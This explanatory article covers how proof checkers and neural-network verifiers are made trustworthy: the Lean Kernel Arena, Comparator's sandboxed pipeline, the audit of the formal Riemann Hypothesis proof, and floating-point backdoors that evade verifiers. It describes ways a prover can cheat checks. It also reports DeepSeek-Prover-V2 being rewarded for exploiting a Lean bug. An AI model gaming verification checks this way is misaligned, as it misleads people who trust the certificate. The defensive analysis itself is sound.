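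Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

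If two checkers share even a small fraction of their errors, the second can lose most of its benefit. Suppose each checker has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw.

- If the flaws are independent, both checkers have one with probability 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000.
- If a tenth of each checker's risk comes from mistakes that affect both, the probability is at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000.

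The second checker still helps in the second case, but about ten times less than the first calculation suggests.

Knight and Leveson chose the inputs for their experiment at random, unlike someone attacking a proof checker. Random inputs would almost never trigger two unrelated bugs at once, whereas the Collatz proof did so by design. Having different people write the checkers therefore protects less against a prover that searches for flaws than against accidents.

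Checkers can also be less independent than intended. Those written by the same AI model may share a misunderstanding, as may the agents in Philipp's verification farm.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to compare checkers on a common set of exported proofs. The arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by their speed on Mathlib.

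The arena exposed a problem for independent checkers, since Lean has no complete specification for them to follow. At the launch, Nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. Nobody could prove False this way, because such a theorem is in effect a mislabelled definition. In the project's discussion thread, "Lean Kernel Arena", Breitner still favoured rejecting them, because the official kernel did so and there was little else to use as a specification. Chris Bailey, Nanoda's author, added the check the same day.

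By February, Breitner was asking whether checkers should imitate every quirk of the official kernel. If they do, they may agree only because they copied the same program, but allowing harmless differences can hide the disagreements that reveal bugs. The arena therefore leaves harmless corner cases out of its scoring.

Even so, writing the tests had helped uncover and fix problems in both external checkers by February, when Lean Kernel Arena had five checkers. By 28 November, it listed 36 entries, in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. Several are variants of one another, and two are versions of the official kernel, so there are fewer than 36 independent designs.

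In the November results, 27 entries accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted invalid proofs 29 times in total. Six of those errors were on a single test involving nested types. The six entries that failed it include two pairs of variants, each pair based on one program, so they represent about four designs. Knight and Leveson found the same pattern, although the arena's tests are not a random sample. Developers add invalid proofs that some checker has accepted or seems likely to accept, so the tests concentrate on difficult features.

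Turning a flaw into a test can help every checker, including those written later. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* checks for the bug behind the Collatz disproof. Lean4Lean now rejects the test, but metalean-fast, one of the November entries, still accepts it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* covers the faulty equality record. The Python checker rpylean accepts the false proof in the results on that test's page, but rejects it by the November results.

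Nanoda rejects all 97 invalid proofs, but this score may overstate how many of the rules it checks correctly. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the arena records any failure by Nanoda as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof would get the same credit as finding the mistake. A crash would still be safe for the user, who does not end up with a false theorem.

### Do these searches make kernels converge on correctness?

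The four Lean releases from 22 July to 14 September fixed one, one, three and three newly identified soundness flaws, not counting the possible one. That is eight in 54 days, with no decline. The Lean 3 kernel, by comparison, had no reported soundness bugs. If a program does not change, it is plausible that AI systems will find its remaining flaws and developers will fix them until none are left, but the Lean releases show no sign of this.

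The number of flaws found cannot alone show how many remain, because it also depends on how hard people search and how good their tools are. During 2026, people searched harder and their tools improved. The count would look the same whether only a few flaws remained and searches had just become good enough to find them, or many more were still to be found.

Rediscoveries are more informative, for the same reason that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the total number is roughly

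> N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If one search found six flaws and another found five, with three in common, the estimate would be a total of ten flaws, of which the searches had found eight. If they had none in common, the estimate would have no upper limit. Searches with similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

The 2026 record contains one possible rediscovery, the Nanoda bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported before Kumar published the proof that exploited it. According to the extracts from de Moura's postmortem that skybrian reproduces, Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available. If he is right, attackers gained the same ability then, and users were at risk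 until they installed the fixes.

The first fixes did not remove every flaw from the kernel. The faulty equality record was present in versions 4.28.0 and 4.33.0, so it remained after the August hardening. New features can also introduce flaws, as they did in Lean 4.

Some of the hardening in version 4.34.0 goes beyond repairing individual bugs and can block flaws that nobody has found yet. The kernel now type-checks the recursion principles it generates and confirms that each computation rule preserves the type of the expression. This second check can catch mistakes in generating the principles before they do damage. The kernel also rejects certain irregular type definitions that the front end already refused, so metaprograms can no longer get them accepted by bypassing the front end. Soundness proofs for checkers such as con-leche can also block undiscovered flaws.

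Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel rejected all of the arena's invalid proofs. This is good evidence that the known flaws have not returned, but it does not rule out flaws that no test covers. Users who keep their exported proofs can recheck them with later versions of several checkers, which may reveal that a proof was accepted only because of a bug that has since been fixed.

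## How is a proof too long to read certified?

People certify a proof too long to read by reading only the theorem's statement and using programs to check the rest. Someone other than the prover writes the statement, a tool turns the submitted proof into plain data, and several checkers test whether the data proves that statement. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis this way. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it a day earlier.

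### Why a successful build is not enough

A user builds a Lean project by running Lean on its files, and Lean reports an error if a proof fails. This works well when the author is honest, but a Lean file is also a program, which gives an untrusted author more options. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), a guide to checking a Lean library about error-correcting codes, warns that malicious code anywhere in the library or in Lean itself can spoil the verification or destroy files.

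Some tricks need no malicious code. Suppose a file is presented as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, but earlier in the file the author defines a new "Prime", which means "at least 1", and arranges for Lean to use it in place of the usual definition. The theorem statement still looks correct, but its proof is trivial, since every even number n from 4 upwards is 1 + (n − 1). The build succeeds, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

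| What the author does | What exposes it |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves a gap in an earlier lemma, or adds the conclusion as an axiom | Listing the axioms that the theorem depends on |
| Adds a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel | Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel |
| Changes a definition or a piece of notation in the statement | Comparing the theorem with a statement that somebody else wrote |
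| Runs code that tampers with Lean or with the user's files | Building in a sandbox and checking the result outside it |

A tool named lean4checker replays the proof, but it reads Lean's compiled files without validating their format. The Lean Language Reference warns that an attacker could exploit this by crafting a compiled file with invalid contents.

A prover can benefit from such gaps without any intent to deceive. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which it had trained to write Lean proofs by rewarding attempts that passed Lean's check. The smaller of its two versions appeared to solve competition problems that the larger one could not. Lean users found that these solutions relied on a bug in the old version of Lean DeepSeek was using, which failed to report certain unfinished proofs. The bug was in Lean's error reporting, not its kernel, but the training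 had still rewarded attempts that were not proofs.

Breitner, who wrote con-leche, considers deliberate cheating a theoretical concern so far. He reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The DeepSeek model did not have to look for a bug deliberately. Training reinforced whatever passed the check, so an attempt that hit the bug by luck was enough for the model to start exploiting it regularly.

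### What Comparator does

The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) built Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions, where entrants have an incentive to cheat. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package directory, describes these steps:

1. The user writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and puts "sorry" in place of the proof. It imports only files that the user trusts. A separate settings file names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
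2. Comparator builds the challenge inside a sandbox. The build can read the computer's files, but apart from the system's device files it can write only to the project's build directory.
3. In a second sandbox, which cannot write to the build directory, a program named lean4export turns the compiled challenge into a list of declarations, meaning definitions, axioms and theorems with their proofs.
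4. Comparator repeats steps 2 and 3 for the submitted solution.
5. It compares the statement in the challenge with the one in the solution, along with every declaration that the statement uses. It also compares the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially.
6. It goes through everything the proof depends on and rejects the solution if it finds an axiom that is not on the list.
7. It replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for it, through Nanoda.

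Step 5 catches the false proof of Goldbach's conjecture because the two files define "Prime" differently. Step 3 removes the author's code. The export has no tactics or notation and contains no program for the checker to run, so it could harm the user only by exploiting a bug in a program that reads it. Comparator also avoids loading compiled Lean files for safety, because Lean copies their contents straight into its memory and follows the pointers it finds there. SafeVerify, an older tool that Reservoir also lists, compares two compiled files directly. The PutnamBench leaderboard, which ranks AI provers on competition problems, has used SafeVerify to check some submissions.

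If Comparator accepts a solution, the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms, and has passed the kernel. This guarantee has conditions:

- The challenge, its imports and the project's settings are trustworthy.
- The user has not already built the solution outside the sandbox. Its code could have altered the challenge, so that Comparator would then confirm the wrong theorem.
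- The sandbox works, and the user does not run Comparator from an account with special privileges.
- Lean's kernel is correct. With Nanoda switched on, it is enough that one of the two is correct, because both must accept.

The guarantee is weaker when the solver must supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose a user wants to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The challenge is to supply a statement P and a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when P does, and the user expects P to be either "true" or "false". A solver can choose the Riemann Hypothesis itself as P. The proof then takes one step, and Comparator accepts an answer that contains no information. According to Reservoir's page, a further check, possibly by a person, is therefore required whenever a solver fills in a definition.

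### The joint statement on the Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note on his website. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began serious work on the problem on 6 October and made the decisive advance on 15 November. The note only outlines the argument. The proof itself is a library of 175,187 Lean files, called modules.

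On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. It expresses "full confidence" in the proof and goes through four criteria from a post published on the Xena Project blog nine days earlier.

| Check | What it excludes | What people still have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
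| The statement is Mathlib's own definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts had vetted | A statement that the prover shaped to suit the proof | The experts' reading of the definition |
| Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export | Missing files, and errors on a single computer | The compiler and export tool that they all used |
| Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode matched the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | Altered definitions, notation or wording | The comparison tools and the copy of Mathlib |
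| Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the export | Invalid steps, and exploits that work on only some of the checkers | That no combination of flaws let a false proof past all of them, and that the logic is sound |

Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes a detail that Mint left out: the soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron hold "relative to set theory". Someone who accepts those proofs and the set theory behind them does not also need to take Lean's logic on faith.

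The second check adds less certainty than the others, because a valid export is a proof wherever it came from, even if the published source would produce a different one. But because everyone obtained the same file, they all checked the same proof, and anyone can confirm that they have the right copy by comparing a short fingerprint.

### One mathematician's record of the checks

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of his own checks while they were running. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these results as of 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

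| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| Replay every compiled module through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| Check every compiled module with Lean4Lean | All accepted, five of them only after he raised a limit on the number of steps |
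| Check the full export with Nanoda | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Check the full export with the latest con-leche | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Match the five theorems with the challenge, using con-leche | All five match |
| Check the full export with Lean's kernel | Still running |
| Run Comparator from start to finish | Still running, though the statement and axiom checks had passed |
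| Check the full export with the con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined |

The export contains 1,468,418 declarations and takes up 61.6 GB. Con-leche finished it in minutes, but Lean's kernel was much slower because it can use only one processor thread at a time. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), neither Sutherland's run of the kernel on the export nor his full Comparator run had finished by his update of 22 November.

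The joint statement, published the day before that update, lists the official kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export. This is consistent with Sutherland's log, since other people were running checks too. Con-ron had declined the proof because that version did not support one of the types in it. The con-leche supplied with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof for the same reason, and a newer con-leche then accepted it, so the communities may also have used a newer con-ron.

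Sutherland compiled the library and replayed its modules with Lean 4.33.1, but Lean's developers fixed three bugs that allowed proofs of False in version 4.34.0. Unless they also fixed them in the older series, the replay used a kernel with known flaws. Lean4Lean ran on the same version's runtime, so its check was not fully independent. Exploiting these flaws requires deliberately constructed input, and nobody has reported finding any in Alpöge's library. Still, the results from Nanoda and con-leche are stronger evidence, because both read the export and neither ran on that version of Lean.

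Sutherland also ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a model from the same family as the prover operated the checkers. This would be a serious weakness if nobody else could repeat the checks, but he published the files, their fingerprints, the logs and the commands. A sceptic can download the export and run con-leche on a computer with about 50 GB of memory, without building any of Alpöge's code.

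Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. This is nearly right about the proof's individual steps, though the programs would not all need to have the same bug, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. The article leaves out the possibility that every program worked correctly but the theorem they checked was not the Riemann Hypothesis.

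### Auditing the statement

Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis takes up two lines of Lean. In ordinary notation, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, it is:

> for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

An auditor reads this one condition at a time. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, the "trivial" zeros that the hypothesis leaves out. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1, where it is undefined. The condition s ≠ 1 keeps that value from affecting the result.

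A small error in the definition could have made the statement vacuous. If n could be any complex number, every s would equal −2(n + 1) for some n, namely n = −s/2 − 1. The second condition would then exclude every s, and the "Riemann Hypothesis" would be true only because it applied to nothing. The kernel would accept a short proof of it, and Comparator would confirm the match if the challenge contained the same error.

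The auditor also has to know what ζ means in Mathlib. If Mathlib defined it as the constant function 1, it would have no zeros and the statement would again be empty. Checking what Mathlib proves about ζ is easier than reading its definition, which depends on many others; the exported challenge contains 51,692 declarations. Mathlib contains proofs that ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that ζ is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function defined on all complex numbers except 1 has both properties, so Mathlib's ζ must be the right one, however it is defined.

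The use of these definitions in other proofs is further evidence that they are correct. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they and others developed this part of Mathlib, including the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. They used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem that certain sequences, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …, contain infinitely many primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have made that proof fail. Their paper appeared more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so neither he nor Claude could have adapted the statement to the proof.

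Another method is to derive consequences from the finished theorem. Head Topics reports that Sutherland tested whether Alpöge's theorem yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Lagarias's inequality about sums of divisors would be a good test because it does not involve the zeta function. An error in Mathlib's definition of ζ would probably block the derivation.

Auditors also need to check which claim a name refers to. In a note, Alpöge claims the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", a name mathematicians use for several claims of different strength. Sutherland specifies that the theorem in the library covers only Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. The joint statement certifies only the original Riemann Hypothesis.

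A proof checker cannot fully confirm that a formal statement has its intended meaning because, as Pollack pointed out, that meaning is informal. A program can prove that two formal statements are equivalent, but a person must decide whether either expresses what Riemann meant. A language model could offer an opinion, as a colleague could, but that opinion would not be a proof. An audit can reduce the work enough for a specialist to do it in an afternoon. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the specialist has to read a two-line definition and a few theorems about ζ instead of 17 million lines.

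### When the statement is in dispute

Mathematicians argued about the statement itself in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem about them asks, roughly, whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers the same day showing that certain fluid equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Mathematicians then asked whether a result with an outside force answers the original question.

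Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them is enough. In two of them, a flow without any outside force always stays smooth. In the other two, a flow can break down, and a force is allowed as long as it is smooth and dies away quickly enough. A proof of breakdown under such a force can therefore satisfy the wording of the prize problem, but it does not show whether a fluid can break down without one, which many mathematicians regard as the real question.

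A proof checker cannot settle this dispute, because both versions can be written in Lean and a kernel would check a proof of either in the same way. The Riemann Hypothesis avoided such a dispute because mathematicians already agreed on how to state it and the formal version was in a public library before anyone had a proof. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a further Navier–Stokes result, which Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

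### Is a certificate enough?

There are good reasons to accept the certificate. Hindustan Times, in its article on machine checking, calls acceptance by Lean as close to a confirmation as anyone can offer for now. Human refereeing also gives less certainty than people often assume. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture stopped at 99% certainty, even though they had a human-readable text.

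For this proof, the certificate is also more reliable than its author's explanation. Alpöge built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a setting that resembles the whole numbers but is easier to work with. Stepanov's method counts how many times a function is zero at the same point, which involves a kind of differentiation that whole numbers lack. Alpöge instead uses a chain of transformations known as theta lifts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from the note in which Alpöge credits Claude with finding the right length for the chain, about √X steps for a sum with X terms. Alpöge also admits in a footnote that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". The kernel doesn't use this explanation, which would be of little help to a referee.

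Other mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard, who was excited by the solution but called its origin in AI "slightly unsatisfying". He also noted that nobody has fully understood the argument yet. Terence Tao had explained in March that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing fields. A certificate shows that the hypothesis is true, which most of them already believed, but it does not explain the new ideas.

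The two groups disagree less than it might seem. The joint statement expresses hope that mathematicians will explain the proof's ideas, and Sutherland called the result a human triumph but noted that much work remains to understand it. The evidence that the theorem is true is already very strong. A readable argument would add a check independent of all the programs and let people apply the methods elsewhere.

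That argument may take a long time to appear. Alpöge wrote of a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called the figure a joke and apologised for the confusion. He also conceded that the Lean code is "full of garbage" and that much of it may be unnecessary. Poor code does not weaken the certificate, and the checkers can help tidy it, since anyone can delete a section, rebuild the library and see whether the proof still checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft exposition, but as of December no journal had published a complete account.

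Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a different proof, more than 900 pages long, without AI assistance, but he says it is far from ready. If it holds up, it will support the hypothesis without relying on Lean, though it will not explain Alpöge's argument.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded its $1 million prize for the problem. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and does not question the formal verification. It acknowledges that the rules date from a time when formal proof was much less developed but maintains that their principles remain valid. A certificate alone does not satisfy those principles, because they include both correctness and "the broad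 acceptance that flows from understanding".

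## What can be proved about a neural network?

A trained neural network is a mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it. The usual theorem has this form:

> for every input x in a region R, the output f(x) satisfies a condition P.

In the most common case, called local robustness, R contains a photograph and every version of it in which no pixel has changed by more than some small amount. P requires the network to give all of them the same label. Testing can't establish this because R contains far too many images. The theorem covers only variations on that one photograph.

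Programs that try to prove such theorems are called verifiers. As with SAT solvers, a counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it, but a verifier's claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check.

### Bounds and cases

A network is built from units that add up weighted inputs and then apply a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Here is a very small network:

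> f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, records only the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither.
4. f therefore lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

This proves that f is always above 0.5, but not that it is always above 0.7, which is also true. In this region f equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so its exact range is 0.8 to 1.2. The interval method gets a lower bound of 0.6 because it combines a sum that requires x₁ = 0.9 with a difference that requires x₁ = 1.1. The method is sound because everything it proves is true, but incomplete because it fails to prove some true claims.

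The network 2·ReLU(x₂) computes the same values in this region, and interval arithmetic gives its exact range. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses theorems that guarantee a similar replacement, at least approximately, for networks in general. However, the replacement may be exponentially large.

Bound propagation loses less information because it keeps formulas in x₁ and x₂ instead of bare numbers. In the example it finds f = 2x₂ and so gets the exact range. The problem becomes harder if x₁ can be as low as 0.5. Then z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.7, and ReLU(z) is no longer a single straight line. The verifier replaces it with a line that is never below it, 0.875(z + 0.1), which gives

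> f ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.875(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = 0.125x₁ + 1.875x₂ − 0.0875 ≥ 0.725.

Intervals alone would give a lower bound of only 0.2. The verifier can improve on 0.725 by splitting the region in two. Where z is at least 0, f = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. Where z is at most 0, f = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. So f is never below 0.8, which is its exact minimum.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these two ideas. It computes bounds with straight lines, adjusts the slopes of some of the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits any region that the bounds leave undecided. It also tightens the bounds using the condition that defines each case, such as z ≥ 0. It handles many cases at once on a graphics processor, but each ReLU whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases, so 100 of them could require up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

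### Why exact verification is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but a fast method for finding counterexamples that works on every network would also solve SAT and thousands of other hard problems quickly.

To turn a formula into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the clause "x or not y", the unit ReLU(y − x) gives 1 when x is false and y is true, which is the only way to violate the clause, and 0 otherwise. The total of these units, one per clause, is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the formula. Because the inputs could also be fractions, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, and adds these values into a second total. The claim "no input makes both totals 0" is then true exactly when the formula has no solution.

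Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used a similar construction to test verifiers. He generated 100 formulas, half of which had solutions, with up to 100 variables each, and turned them into networks. In 2026 α,β-CROWN and three other verifiers solved all 100, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in many instances.

### Which networks can verifiers handle?

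Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven verifiers on 25 sets of problems, with α,β-CROWN in first place. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against twelve other verifiers on 30 sets. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The table shows its results on some of these problems.

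| Network | Parameters | What must hold | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions | 13,000 | One of ten rules about the advice, over a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when selected pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |
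| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | A second network judges the vehicle in the image to be at about the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Predictors for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | The error stays within limits, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 | 0 | 77 |

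The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network in the 2026 competition and was also used in 2025. Some of its 18 problems allow a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but 77 of their 200 problems remained unsolved, after the organisers had removed the easy cases. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply computed values together and use functions that are harder to bound than ReLU.

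Another useful measure is the share of ordinary images for which a proof succeeds. Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. One classifier labelled 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0% that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. Another classifier, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 35.5% that the label would stay correct under changes of that size.

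The verifier vibecheck came second in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded errors. Eight of the other verifiers gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. α,β-CROWN did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times and Agate 955 times. A late bug that garbled Agate's counterexamples caused some of its failures.

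These counts can include false proofs. The organisers accept a verifier's claim that no counterexample exists unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. ACT, a verifier that finished tenth, reported proving all 200 vision-transformer claims, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No one produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may have an unusually good method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong, and the competition cannot determine which. Another problem set, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. It catches some false proofs, but only on the networks its designers built.

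### When the computer rounds

Verifiers usually prove theorems about networks that calculate with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³, because the format has no room for the last digit. So 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, although 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1.

Rounding can affect both the verifier and the network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient search for counterexamples to robustness claims that a complete verifier had certified. It also describes networks built to make an incomplete verifier return wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network with a hidden backdoor and weights that caused rounding errors in the optimisation software some verifiers rely on. Other researchers later tested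 eight verifier set-ups on this network, and three set-ups missed the backdoor.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can fail even if it handles its own rounding correctly. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right. The unit gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They connected it so that a 0 would make the network choose wrong labels. The resulting network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

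They also built three backdoors that depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. One adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it. In that order, the result is 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images that the computer processes together. With another of these backdoors, the same software on the same graphics processor classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

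Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, using 100 images for each network:

| What triggers the backdoor | Configurations that caught it | Did it activate in practice? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical precision | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, easiest version for verifiers | 10 of 10 | In 5 of 8 computing environments |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 | In 1 of 8 |
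| Order of addition, the version with 512 ones | 0 of 10 | In none of the 8 |

A theorem that is true of the network in exact arithmetic can therefore be false of the network that actually runs. Lean's string function had a similar problem, because its compiled version did not match its logical definition.

Even a network from a trusted source, with no planted backdoor, is not entirely safe. Szász and colleagues cite work showing that changing the order of operations can be enough to make a network misclassify inputs. They prove that interval arithmetic gives correct bounds for the running network if it follows exactly the same order, precision and rounding as the network. This works when the order is fixed and known, but on many parallel processors the order varies from run to run. They offer no practical method for that case.

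The competition's organisers have also had to handle rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples whose inputs lay slightly outside the permitted region, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both be marked correct. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers check it by running the network in one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the claim only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but verifiers that reported a proof are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so borderline cases have no answer that holds on every computer.

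### Certificates for network verifiers

A verifier can support the answer "no counterexample exists" with a certificate, as SAT solvers do. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this ability to the Marabou verifier in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Marabou's certificates are trees in which each branching point splits a case in two and each end point shows that its case is impossible.

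Take the claim that f is above 0.75 in the small network, with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.1. In a counterexample, f would be at most 0.75. One split is enough to rule this out:

| Case | Inequalities to add | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ ≥ x₂, so f = 2x₂ | 2x₂ ≤ 0.75, and twice 0.4 ≤ x₂ | 0.8 ≤ 0.75 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂, so f = x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.75, 0.5 ≤ x₁ and 0.4 ≤ x₂ | 0.9 ≤ 0.75 |

The certificate lists the split and a multiplier for each inequality. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, multiplies and adds the inequalities, and looks for a contradiction. It doesn't have to search for the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable ones exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. If a rounding error made Marabou miss a counterexample, the check fails at one of the end points and the user gets a warning.

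These certificates can be very long. Isac and colleagues point out that a method for writing reasonably short ones for every network would settle a major open problem by showing that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists expect to be false.

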